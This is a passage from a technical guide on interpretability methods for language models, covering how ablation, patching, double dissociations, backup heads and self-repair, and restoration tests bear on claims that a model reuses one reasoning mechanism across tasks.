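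Patching has a similar problem, because any activation copied from another run may change the output. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. The output moved by 0.194 when the prompt that supplied the activations contained the original cue, and by 0.189 when that prompt's cue named a different option. Nearly all of the effect was therefore independent of which option the cue named.

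A later version replaced the cue with a neutral sentence of the same length to keep the token positions aligned. The part of the effect that depended on the option was then −0.0017 (interval −0.041 to 0.022). A sham donor whose cue named a nonexistent option had about ten times the effect of a real donor. If Eftekharizadeh had reported only the first patch, the explanation would have seemed to use the cue.

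The patch that copies a sum of 13 into the lease problem also needs to be compared with a patch from an unrelated sentence of the same length. If the unrelated patch makes "March" less likely by just as much, the evidence for reuse has to come from "January" becoming more likely.

### When damage elsewhere counts against reuse

Specificity seems to conflict with reuse. If a model uses one addition mechanism for calendar problems, clock problems and plain sums, removing it should impair all three. Li and Subramani raise the possibility that the components common to their own tasks are reusable operations that help the model generalise. The lack of specificity in their results would then reflect how the model works rather than a flaw in the method.

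A small specificity gap doesn't distinguish reuse from general importance, because in both cases removing the candidate would damage many tasks. Averaging over every other task makes this worse, because it treats tasks that should share the mechanism as controls. If removing the addition candidate lowers scores by 40 points on calendar problems, 38 on clock problems and 2 on alphabetical order, the average loss on the other two tasks is 20. A better test compares the 38-point loss on clock problems, which should share the mechanism, with the 2-point loss on alphabetical order, which should not.

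To make that comparison fair, researchers can state before they intervene which prompts the model should do worse on and which it should not. If the addition claim is right, the intervention should impair performance on calendar, clock and plain-sum problems, but have little effect on alphabetical ordering or naming the month in which a lease starts. A drop on clock problems would then support the claim, while a similar drop on alphabetical ordering would count against it.

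Such a prediction can be hard to meet by chance. Suppose researchers test a candidate addition mechanism on eight prompt families and predict that disrupting it will reduce performance most on four of them. If the candidate has nothing to do with addition and all eight families are equally easy to disrupt, the four largest losses will fall on exactly the predicted families only once in 70 times. This calculation fails if the predicted families are harder than the others, so researchers still need to match the two groups in difficulty. And if disrupting a proposed mechanism should reduce performance on every prompt, this test can't distinguish the mechanism from a generally important component.

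Intervening on a candidate mechanism may damage a task as predicted only because that task's prompts are easily disrupted. A double dissociation addresses this by testing two candidates. Intervening on each should damage a different task and spare the other. In the invented results below, both candidates and the random set have the same number and types of components, from the same layers.

| Components removed | Loss on calendar problems | Loss on alphabetical order |
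|---|---|---|
| Addition candidate | 45 points | 5 points |
| Alphabetical candidate | 6 points | 40 points |
| Random components | 4 points | 3 points |

The addition candidate's results alone could mean that calendar problems are easier to disrupt. This is unlikely, because removing the alphabetical candidate does far more damage to alphabetical order and leaves calendar problems almost intact. Neither general importance nor a difference in difficulty easily explains both results.

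*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports a small double dissociation between 30 factual questions and 30 language puzzles. Disabling the recall circuits reduced factual accuracy by a reported 15% without affecting reasoning, and disabling the reasoning circuits impaired reasoning without affecting recall. A 15-point loss on 30 questions would be only four or five questions, so the result needs repeating on a much larger set. The factual questions and the puzzles also differ greatly in format, which makes them easier to separate than two kinds of reasoning in the same format would be.

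Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They sorted 46 tasks in advance into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, based on the brain networks that support similar abilities in people. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they selected the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task, using only problems where the model had answered both the original and the altered version correctly.

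They then replaced these neurons' activations while the model worked on other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same group and 2.5% on tasks from different groups. The pattern held in every group:

| Source of the neurons | Loss on other tasks in the group | Loss on tasks in other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
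| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The damage was selective in both directions, so general importance is an unlikely explanation. Shared vocabulary might still explain some of it, since physical problems mention materials and social problems mention feelings. GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks, showed only the broad division between language and everything else. Han and colleagues found that neuron overlap provided information about the groups that similarity in the prompts' meanings did not. Both findings count against a purely semantic explanation, though GPT-2 differs from the other models in many ways besides failing these tasks.

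These results also show that neurons can matter across tasks in large models. Li and Subramani's low recurrence figures don't rule this out, because the two studies measured different things. Han and colleagues ranked neurons separately for each task, while Li and Subramani counted how often the same neurons appeared in the circuits for individual examples. A neuron could rank highly for two tasks without appearing in the circuits for most examples of either.

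Selective damage to a group of tasks is far from enough to show that they share a reasoning step. The formal reasoning group covers arithmetic, logic and computer code, and nine of its 20 tasks are various forms of arithmetic problem. Its neurons might add numbers, process symbols or prepare short numerical answers, and disrupting some of these functions could account for much of the damage within the group. Han and colleagues also note that many of the tasks have not been tested directly against brain activity, so the groups are informed predictions.

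For a narrower claim about addition, the most useful spared prompts would come from the same group. Formal logic and number sorting are better choices than questions about people's feelings because they are more like arithmetic, and some of these prompts use the same symbols. If removing the addition candidate also damages performance on them, the candidate may contain general components, or the model may use addition in a task where the researchers did not expect it. Testing smaller pieces of the candidate could help separate these explanations. Either way, the original prediction has failed, and the researchers need new prompts to test a revised one.

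## Testing necessity: does the reasoning fail without the candidate?

A candidate is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when researchers remove the candidate and leave the rest of the model running. Any such claim is relative to a set of prompts, to the value that replaces the candidate's activations, and to a measure of the behaviour. Changing any of these can change the result. The usual summary is the share of the behaviour that disappears:

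share lost = (intact score − ablated score) / (intact score − baseline)

The baseline is the score of a model that can't do the task, which is 0 for a logit difference and chance for accuracy. Suppose removing a candidate lowers accuracy on two-option questions from 90% to 55%. Chance is 50%, so the model has lost 35 of its 40 points above baseline, or 88%. Dividing by 90 instead would give 39%, which understates the loss because the model is now close to guessing. A fuller measure also subtracts the damage caused by removing a matched random set.

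Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used this formula with a baseline of 0 in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied how Pythia-1B chooses "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". Their circuit consists of one attention head and 18 neurons. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages reduced the model's preference for the right verb, measured as a difference in log probability, from 3.48 to 0.76, a loss of 78%. Because 0.76 is positive, the model still preferred the right verb on average, so a count of correct answers might have shown a much smaller loss.

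Some researchers use "necessity" for a different experiment. In *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B short sets of rules and facts and asked for one letter's truth value. They copied in the activations of 14 heads from a prompt with a different question, while holding all other heads at their original values. On a scale where −1 means no change and 1 means a complete switch to the other question's answer, the result was 0.98. When they left any one of four groups of heads out of the copying, it fell to between −0.25 and −1.02. All four groups are therefore necessary for the switch. But Hong and colleagues did not remove a group from a running model, and the heads they held fixed could not compensate.

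### What replaces the candidate

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a useful way to compare replacement values. They take two matched prompts with different answers and find the midpoint between a component's activations on them. They then express any replacement as a dose:

dose = (replacement − midpoint) / (original − midpoint)

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 inserts the full signal for the other answer. In the invented example below, a component's activation is 12 on a prompt whose answer is "March" and 8 on a matched prompt whose answer is "January". The midpoint is 10, which is also the component's average over many prompts.

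| Ablation of the "March" prompt | New value | Dose | What it removes | Unnatural state it may create |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | Everything, including the part common to all prompts | A value the component never takes |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | Whatever varies between the reference prompts | A blend that no single prompt produces |
| Resampled | 8 | −1 | The original information, which another prompt's information replaces | A natural value that conflicts with the rest of the run |
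| Optimal | Perhaps 10.5 | +0.25 | Whatever no constant can supply | A constant unlike any real activation |

Zero ablation is the simplest kind, but *Interpretability in the Wild* objects that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average activation. In the example, 10 of the 12 units are the same on a typical prompt. Zero ablation could break the behaviour by removing those 10 units, even if the 2 units that distinguish "March" don't matter.

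Mean ablation keeps whatever the reference prompts have in common. Wang, Variengien and colleagues wanted to remove the information that a name was repeated, so they took their averages from sentences with three different names. They also averaged within each sentence template to preserve the grammar. If every reference prompt for the lease problem started in June, the average would still carry "June". An average can also supply a plausible wrong value. If a model encodes sums along a line, the average of its activations for 13 and 15 may look like its activation for 14, and the model would then answer "February".

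The dose also varies between prompts under mean ablation. If a component's activations on two matched prompts are 11 and 10.8, replacing 11 with the overall average of 10 gives a dose of −9. Most of that change is unrelated to the difference between the two answers. Ahmad and colleagues found that pairs with a small difference received large doses in real data.

Resampled ablation copies a value from another prompt, so it both removes correct information and adds wrong information. If the other prompt's answer is "January", the logit difference between "March" and "January" will probably fall further than under mean ablation. Results also depend on which prompt supplies the value. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 alternative prompts and still described the individual results as noisy.

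Optimal ablation searches for the constant that does the least damage. Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can do less damage on the prompts used for the search. Any remaining damage therefore isn't due to a badly chosen constant, which makes the test conservative. However, if most answers are "March", the search may find a constant that favours "March". Researchers can prevent this by balancing the answers and testing on separate prompts.

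The choice of ablation method can affect the conclusion as well as the size of the effect, as in the study of word frequency in Pythia models. A claim of necessity is therefore stronger if it holds under both mean and resampled ablation, which have different weaknesses.

### When the model fails for the wrong reason

A candidate can pass the test because removing it breaks the model in general. The first MLP block, for example, would probably pass a necessity test for almost any task, including calendar arithmetic. Wang and colleagues could remove any single MLP block from GPT-2 Small except the first without ruining performance on the name task. Yao and colleagues left the first block out of their circuit search because ablating it was destructive everywhere.

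Researchers can detect such damage by measuring how much the model's predictions change on unrelated text. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed 11 heads that copy names in GPT-2 Small and found a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.09 from the original predictions on such text. The divergence was 0.24 when they removed three of those heads and eight random ones. It rose to 0.47 when the other eight were instead the heads with the largest effects on the output after the first three were gone, so choosing heads only for their importance did much more damage to unrelated predictions.

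The model's mistakes are also informative. Suppose the candidate adds the two numbers in calendar problems. Without it, the model should still classify the question as one about months and answer with a month. The answer may be the starting month if no sum reaches the later components. The table gives two invented outcomes with the same accuracy.

| Answer to 100 calendar problems | Intact model | Only the addition lost | General damage |
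|---|---|---|---|
| Right month | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Starting month | 4 | 60 | 8 |
| Another month | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Not a month | 1 | 3 | 50 |

A logit difference between "March" and "January" could fall to zero in both cases, because it compares only those two words. Researchers should therefore also report how often the output is a valid answer, and write down the mistake they expect before they intervene. The expected mistake depends on the replacement value, since a missing sum and a sum of 14 should lead to different answers.

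Hong and colleagues produced a predictable mistake in a three-layer transformer that they trained on their logic problems. Each problem contained two separate chains of rules and a question about one of them. When the question was about the simpler chain, the second layer's attention heads produced a signal that identified it. Subtracting the average of this signal made the model consistently give the correct first word for the other chain. The model could still find an answer, but for the wrong chain, as we would expect if the intervention removed only the choice of chain.

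The reverse intervention worked less well. Adding the signal to questions about the other chain redirected the third layer's attention as expected, but on more than 90% of problems the model didn't produce the right first word for the simpler chain. The signal controls where the third layer attends, but producing the right word also requires the simpler chain's answer to be available there.

Accuracy alone can't show what kind of mistake a model is making. When Merullo and colleagues blocked GPT-2 Medium's content-gatherer heads, accuracy on Colored Objects fell to about the level of guessing. To show that the model had lost only its ability to choose the right object, we would also need to know that its answers were still among the three listed colours.

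### Two routes to the same answer

A candidate can also fail the test even though the model uses it. Suppose components A and B both add 6 and 9, and a later component can produce "March" using the sum from either one. Removing only A then leaves the answer unchanged. *Interpretability in the Wild* uses a similar example of two identical circuits in parallel.

| Components removed | Logit difference | Damage |
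|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 4 |

Testing one component at a time would suggest that neither matters, yet the model can't solve the problem without at least one of them. If *D* is the damage from removing a set of components, the part that single tests miss is

interaction = *D*(A and B) − *D*(A) − *D*(B) = 4 − 0 − 0 = 4

Researchers cannot infer this 4 from removing A and B separately, because removing two irrelevant components would also give 0 and 0. They have to remove both together, which is called joint ablation.

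Testing every combination of heads is impractical, since a model with 400 heads has 79,800 pairs and about 10.6 million triples. Gong and colleagues reduce the work by starting from a set of heads already known to matter. They measure each remaining head's effect on the output with that set present and with it removed, then rank the heads by how much their effects grow. This takes two measurements per head. The method finds components that matter only when the known set is missing, but it depends on a good starting set.

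### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for indirect object identification, they removed all three name-mover heads from GPT-2 Small and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now promoted the right name, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so could reward a model for having more than one way to produce an answer.

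McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. When they ablated one attention layer on factual prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lowered the logit of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. Both changes are called self-repair, although increasing support for an answer is a different effect from reducing opposition to it.

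*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributed 39% of self-repair on the name task to reduced opposition from two heads that normally lower the logits of names. It also found that the backup heads worked differently.

Self-repair also occurs outside these specially designed tasks. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, and for heads in other models too. The repair was imperfect, so ablating a head usually left a small but noticeable change in the logits. They attributed part of the repair to the rescaling step that normalises the residual stream and part to a few neurons that normally counteract the head's output, and they doubted that self-repair has a single cause.

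Later work shows how much self-repair can distort a necessity score. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

The researchers then removed the name movers while holding the backups at their values from the intact model, so the backups could not respond. This reduced the logit difference by a further 0.57, for a total loss of 0.85, or 33% of the original. That is three times the loss from the ordinary test. When they instead froze eight heads chosen by Gong and colleagues' method, the further loss was 0.90, for a total of about 46%. Even these figures may be too low, because the remaining heads and MLP blocks could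 still respond.

Removing more heads could produce a larger effect because it damages the model more. To check, Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. They measured how well their method ranked the documented backups above other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the name movers gave a score of 0.94, while removing the other sets gave an average of 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

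The evidence is weaker beyond this circuit. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the method's scores correlated only weakly with how much each head contributed to repair (average rank correlation 0.12). In eight other models, the chosen heads improved an incomplete circuit more than random heads did, but they beat a stricter comparison in only five of the eight.

### Repair without a replacement

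Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like self-repair is already present before ablation. Suppose a component adds 4 to the logit difference, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.5. The intact model has a difference of 2.5. Removing the component also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the difference falls by 2.5 instead of 4. This looks like a repair of 1.5, but no other component has started adding to the difference in its place.

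The researchers tested the idea on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied these neurons' signal gradually and measured how 81 later neurons and other directions affected the answer. The contributions of 68 changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those 68 moved in the opposite direction to it. Lines fitted to three signal levels also predicted the contributions at intermediate levels fairly well. This is evidence against the tested components switching on only after damage. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they audited.

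Ahmad and colleagues present this as the single explanation for self-repair, but their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. They tested one main task and chose components whose outputs were visibly related to truth or falsity. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule. At a large enough dose, the opposition could also shrink to zero and turn into support, so a fixed response can still promote the right answer.

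Opposition between components is common in undamaged models too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that consecutive layers tended to write partly opposite vectors in five of seven model families, with a typical cosine similarity of about −0.2. Changing the strength of one layer's output changed how strongly the next layer opposed it. Ablating a layer in these models should therefore also remove some of the opposition to it. However, the pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the best-known backup heads, which were found in that model.

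The two kinds of repair have different implications for necessity. If a later neuron just stops opposing the candidate, the fall of 2.5 correctly measures how much the model's answer depends on the candidate, and the direct contribution of 4 overstates it. But if a second component supplies the sum, the small fall reflects a backup route and is little evidence of which route the intact model was using.

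### Can a mechanism with a backup be necessary?

In the example with A and B, the pair is necessary, but A isn't necessary in the ordinary sense, because the model answers correctly without it. It would be misleading to call A necessary just because removing it matters once B is gone, but it would also be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use A.

Wang and colleagues' test of minimality uses the weaker sense. It keeps a head in the circuit if removing some set of other heads makes that head matter. Every head in their circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is reasonable for deciding what belongs in a circuit, but a researcher who can choose any set after seeing the results may find one that makes almost any component look important. Researchers therefore have to use the selection prompts to choose which backups to remove, and they should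 fix that choice before testing.

Three results together fairly describe a candidate with backups: the loss when researchers remove the candidate alone, when they remove it while freezing the backups at their values in the intact model, and when they remove both. If removing the candidate does damage only when the backups are frozen, the intact model relies on the candidate but can manage without it. This is compatible with reuse, because reuse concerns the mechanism a model normally uses.

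Even with joint ablation, researchers may miss some backups. Wang and colleagues removed the same sets of heads from the full model and from their circuit, which already included the eight backups. For one set found by a targeted search, the model's and circuit's logit differences were 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the full model's original logit difference. So a failed necessity test is weaker evidence against a mechanism than a successful, well-controlled test is for it.

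### Necessity in each prompt family

A claim of reuse requires the frozen candidate to be necessary in every prompt family the claim covers. Suppose removing an addition candidate eliminates 88% of the behaviour on calendar problems, 81% on clock problems and 5% on plain sums. The model barely needs the candidate for plain sums, perhaps because it has memorised them, but the average of 58% obscures this. If 800 of 1,000 prompts are calendar problems and the rest are split equally between the other two families, the pooled figure rises to 79%, and the exception is even harder to see.

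Li and Subramani found that their neuron circuits were necessary on average, but removing the one for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged. Each task had its own circuit, so this wasn't a test of reuse, but an average can also hide exceptions in tests of a frozen candidate.

Yao and colleagues give a better example of how to test reuse. They chose their agreement circuit using one sentence template, then reported separately how necessary it was for each of four other kinds of sentence. The last column shows the original preference multiplied by the share lost.

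| Sentences | Preference before ablation | Share lost | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | 3.48 | 78% | 2.7 |
| Subject relative clause | 4.48 | 86% | 3.9 |
| Object relative clause | 4.30 | 76% | 3.3 |
| No intervening phrase | 6.49 | 67% | 4.3 |
| Wikipedia text | 4.29 | 73% | 3.1 |

The circuit matters for all five kinds of sentence. In sentences with no intervening phrase, the model's preference falls by the smallest percentage but the largest amount, so the lower percentage doesn't mean that the circuit does less there. The preference is stronger to begin with, and more of it remains. These sentences provided only 32 pairs, compared with 192 for each of the other templates. For the four new kinds of sentence, the researchers calculated the replacement averages from the test prompts, so using a separate set of prompts would make the comparison cleaner. They also report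 that the circuit failed on templates with an added adverb, which an average over all templates could have hidden.

If the behaviour survives the candidate's removal on one family of prompts, the model may use another mechanism there, or it may have a backup that works only on those prompts. Researchers can search for backups on one set of prompts from that family, then repeat the ablation on the family's held-out prompts with the backups frozen at the values they had before the ablation. If the behaviour now fails, the model was relying on the candidate. If it still survives, the claim of reuse should exclude that family unless further tests find a backup that the search missed.

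## Testing sufficiency: can the candidate bring the reasoning back?

Ablating a candidate shows what the model loses without it. A sufficiency test checks whether the behaviour returns when only the candidate carries the right information. Researchers use "sufficiency" for two different experiments, which can give opposite results on the same components.

### Isolation and restoration

In an isolation test, researchers keep the candidate and ablate everything else. In a restoration test, which is denoising applied to a whole candidate, they run the model on a corrupted prompt and replace only the candidate's activations with those from the clean prompt, while the rest of the model keeps running.

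Suppose the candidate adds the two numbers in "A lease signed in June runs for nine months, so it ends in". Isolation would remove the heads that bring it "June" and "nine" and the components that turn 15 into "March", so the model would fail even if the candidate does all of the addition. For restoration, researchers could run the seven-month version, where the sum is 13 and the answer is "January", and copy in the candidate's output from the nine-month prompt. If the answer changes to "March", the candidate's output carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the rest of the model can use it.

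Isolation therefore suits the claim that a circuit accounts for a whole behaviour, from prompt to answer. A claim of reuse usually concerns one step in a longer computation, so restoration suits it better.

Saha Roy ran both tests on the heads that Qwen3-14B uses to assign diagnosis codes to hospital notes. The isolation test kept between 3 and 100 of the 1,600 heads at the point where the model writes a code's first letter, and replaced the others with averages. However many heads it kept, the model's preference for the letter reversed, with about 0.6 times its original strength. Yet these heads clearly mattered, because ablating just the top three removed 29% of the preference and ablating the top 40 reversed it.

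Saha Roy's explanation is that averaging out some 1,560 heads removes the base of the residual stream that the remaining heads depend on. The result shows that the 40 heads can't make the choice without the rest of the model, and nobody had claimed they could. For the restoration test, Saha Roy copied the heads' outputs into another patient's note, at a point where the model strongly preferred a different letter. Three heads restored 16% of the original preference, eight restored 67% and 40 restored 86%. Random sets of 40 restored 4%.

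*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports an isolation test in six layers of Gemma 4 31B. Keeping four selected heads and setting the other 188 to zero produced error rates of 0.48–0.50 on four tasks where guessing gives 0.50. Removing only the four heads raised the error rate from 0.22–0.27 to 0.43–0.47 on three of the tasks, but only from 0.05 to 0.07 on the fourth. *Borrowed Geometry* concludes that the mechanism is spread across the six layers. The fourth task supports this, but the isolation result adds little, because it would look the same if the four heads did all the task-specific computation and relied on the other 188 for general processing.

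### Reading a recovery score

The usual summary of a restoration test is recovery, the normalised effect from the Colosseum example calculated for a whole candidate. It equals the restored score minus the corrupted score, divided by the clean score minus the corrupted score. A negative value means the candidate pushed the model further from the clean answer. In Saha Roy's test, the eight lowest-ranked heads had a recovery of −0.28 because they normally oppose the letter the model chooses.

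The same recovery can be harder to achieve on one corrupted prompt than on another. Saha Roy also examined the point at which a code diverges from a similar code that the model had named earlier. Eight heads restored 69% of that choice, about the same as for the first letter. Restoring the first letter was harder, though, because the other patient's note had made the model firmly favour a different one. At the point of divergence, the note left the model almost undecided, and it already leaned towards the original choice in nearly half of the cases.

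Recovery can also exceed 1. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations when it answers a question directly with those when it answers after writing out a chain of thought. They identified the learned features active in both cases. To test whether these shared features were enough for the direct answer, they replaced the residual stream at the answer position with the contribution of those features alone. This isolation test is narrow because it leaves other positions and earlier layers intact. Its lower baseline is a residual stream set to zero rather than a corrupted prompt. Across five models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, average recovery was 1.05, compared with 0.45 for random sets of the same number of active features.

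A score of 1.05 means that the model gave its answer a slightly higher probability with the shared features alone than with its full activation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the discarded features had been interfering with the answer. A restoration test can score above 1 for a similar reason. Suppose that on the clean prompt the candidate adds 6 to the logit difference and another component, which opposes the favoured answer, subtracts 1, for a total of 5. On the corrupted prompt the favoured answer switches, so the candidate subtracts 4 and the other component adds 1, for a total of −3. Restoring only the candidate gives 6 + 1 = 7, so the recovery is (7 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 1.25.

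A candidate with a recovery of 1.25 reproduces the model no better than one with a recovery of 0.75. The first candidate is missing something that normally moderates the answer, as was the name circuit that outperformed GPT-2 Small on prompts with both names repeated. Averaging can hide these errors, since a candidate that scores 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the rest has a mean of exactly 1. Reporting the average distance from 1 alongside the mean would reveal them.

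The comparison with random features also varies by model. In the two Qwen3 models, random sets recovered only 7% to 14%, far less than the shared features did. In Llama-3.1-8B, random sets recovered 92% to 94%, compared with 102% to 108% for the shared features. Only about 18 features are active at once in Llama, and around 13 of them are shared, so a random 13 of the 18 will include most of the shared ones. The Llama results are therefore weak evidence that the shared features in particular are sufficient.

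### Two components, three arrangements

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two extreme cases, where a later component needs both of its inputs or only one. In each case, an input is either necessary or sufficient, but not both. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and only components A and B carry the information that differs. The effect of intervening on A depends on how later components combine the outputs of A and B.

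| Arrangement | Clean prompt, A corrupted | Share lost | Corrupted prompt, A restored | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: the answer needs both | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| OR: either one is enough | 4 | 0% | 4 | 1 |
| Sum: each adds 2 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 0.5 |

With an AND arrangement, A is necessary but not sufficient. The lease problem would work this way if A carried the starting month and B the number of months, and the corrupted prompt changed both, as in "A lease signed in February runs for four months". Restoring only "June" gives October (June plus four months), and restoring only "nine" gives November (February plus nine). Neither brings back "March", although restoring both would. Researchers can avoid this problem by corrupting one item at a time, or by restoring A and B together.

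With an OR arrangement, A is sufficient but not necessary. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) gives an example from a small model with several induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Accuracy was about 98% after keeping only the strongest second-layer head, and also about 98% after removing only that head, because the weaker heads could together replace it. The paper describes the heads' effects as additive, which is compatible with an OR in accuracy. For example, if the strongest head adds 3 to the logit difference and the others together add another 3, either contribution alone is enough for a correct answer.

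*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looked for all three arrangements in the circuit for indirect object identification. When a component needed several inputs at once, they almost always came from parts of the circuit with different functions, as the month and the number do in the lease example. Interchangeable inputs usually linked functions in nearby layers.

Two candidates can also be equally necessary but not equally sufficient. Saha Roy compared eight heads chosen by ranking them across all the hospital notes with eight chosen by ranking them separately for each note. Ablating either set removed just over 60% of the model's preference for a code's first letter, but the common set restored 67% of that preference in another note, while the separate sets restored only 45%. A typical note contained 19 choices of first letter, so Saha Roy suspects that each note's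 own ranking included some heads that just happened to matter in that note.

Researchers therefore need both tests. The table assumes that matched random components produce neither effect.

| When researchers remove the candidate | When they restore it | What they can say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour fails | The behaviour returns | The model depends on the candidate, which carries the information that changed | Whether the candidate works out that information or passes it on |
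| The behaviour fails | It does not return | The model needs the candidate and something else | Whether the missing part belongs to the same reasoning step |
| The behaviour survives | The behaviour returns | The candidate can supply the information, but the model can manage without it | Whether the intact model uses the candidate or another route |
| The behaviour survives | It does not return | Neither test supports the candidate | Whether it is part of a larger mechanism that has a backup |

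The last outcome doesn't rule a candidate out. Suppose a model can answer using either A and B together or C and D together. Removing A has no effect because C and D still work, and restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, report a pattern close to the third outcome. They edited learned features linked to relations between words and measured the effect on a probe. The signal that one word is a more general term for another, as "animal" is for "dog", was easy to strengthen but hard to suppress. They suggest the model encodes this relation redundantly. The probe results are evidence about what the activations contain, but the model's answers might not follow the same pattern.

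### Twenty connections or several thousand

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, found the second outcome on a large scale. They used pairs of prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for an event or a thing. Their score was the average logit of at least 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. In each of four models, they ranked the connections between components, then looked for the smallest circuit that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts. They also tested removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections from the full model.

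| Model | Connections in the sufficient circuit | Score left without the top 20 | Lowest score left without another 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1,342 | 1.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 3.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 5.6% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12,017 | 1.5% | 58.3% |

The last column covers other groups of 20 from the 200 highest-ranked connections, including 100 random groups. None did comparable damage, so the top 20 are unusually important, but they are far from enough to restore the behaviour.

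Connections in a chain would produce this gap, because cutting any one link breaks the chain, while restoring it takes every link if the connections outside the circuit stay corrupted. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP block. Punzo and colleagues ablated connections by giving them values from the other prompt, so ablating this one is much like giving the first block "flooded" where the prompt has "inspected". The collapse shows, unsurprisingly, that the model needs the verb at that point, but it doesn't show how the model works out that an inspection calls for a person. The researchers found that the first block has little direct effect on the choice between people and things, and that later MLP blocks have much more.

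Punzo and colleagues also removed the top 20 connections and searched the remaining ones for a backup. The best circuit they found restored less than 6% of the difference. They take this as further evidence that the 20 are necessary, though they acknowledge that a backup could be too spread out for their search to find. A backup for a later step could also exist but lack its input, if the removed connections bring in the verb.

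The sufficient circuits transferred unevenly. On sentences from another dataset with the original target nouns, their accuracy was 95% in GPT-2, 91% in Llama and 70% in Gemma, but only 33% in Qwen. When the researchers also replaced the target nouns with names, the circuits' accuracy fell to between 5% and 52%, although the full models still scored 84% to 94%. A circuit that restores the behaviour on the task used to select it is therefore poor evidence that it will be sufficient on another task. To support a claim of reuse, researchers need to test whether the frozen candidate restores the behaviour in every prompt family the claim covers.

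### Patches that open an unused pathway

A successful restoration can also be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when the candidate is a direction within an activation. Patching along a direction replaces only the activation's projection onto it.

Suppose an MLP block's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 2 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, but no later component uses it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but through later components, a positive value would shift the output towards "March" and a negative value would shift it towards "January". This block does not affect the model's choice. Copying its whole activation from the clean run into the corrupted run changes (−2, 0) to (2, 0), which has no effect on the output.

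Now suppose researchers patch only along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The clean activation's projection onto *v* is √2 and the corrupted one's is −√2, so the patch adds the difference, 2√2, along *v*:

(−2, 0) + 2√2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 2)

The second number is now 2, a value it has on neither prompt, and the model switches to "March". The patch took the difference between the prompts from a number that the rest of the model doesn't use, and applied it to the second number, which normally stays the same. Makelov and colleagues describe the second number as a dormant pathway.

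A necessity test along the same direction would not expose the problem. The average of the two activations is (0, 0). Replacing the clean activation's projection with the average's gives (1, −1), and the negative second number favours "January". The direction would then seem both necessary and sufficient, even though the model never uses this block to choose.

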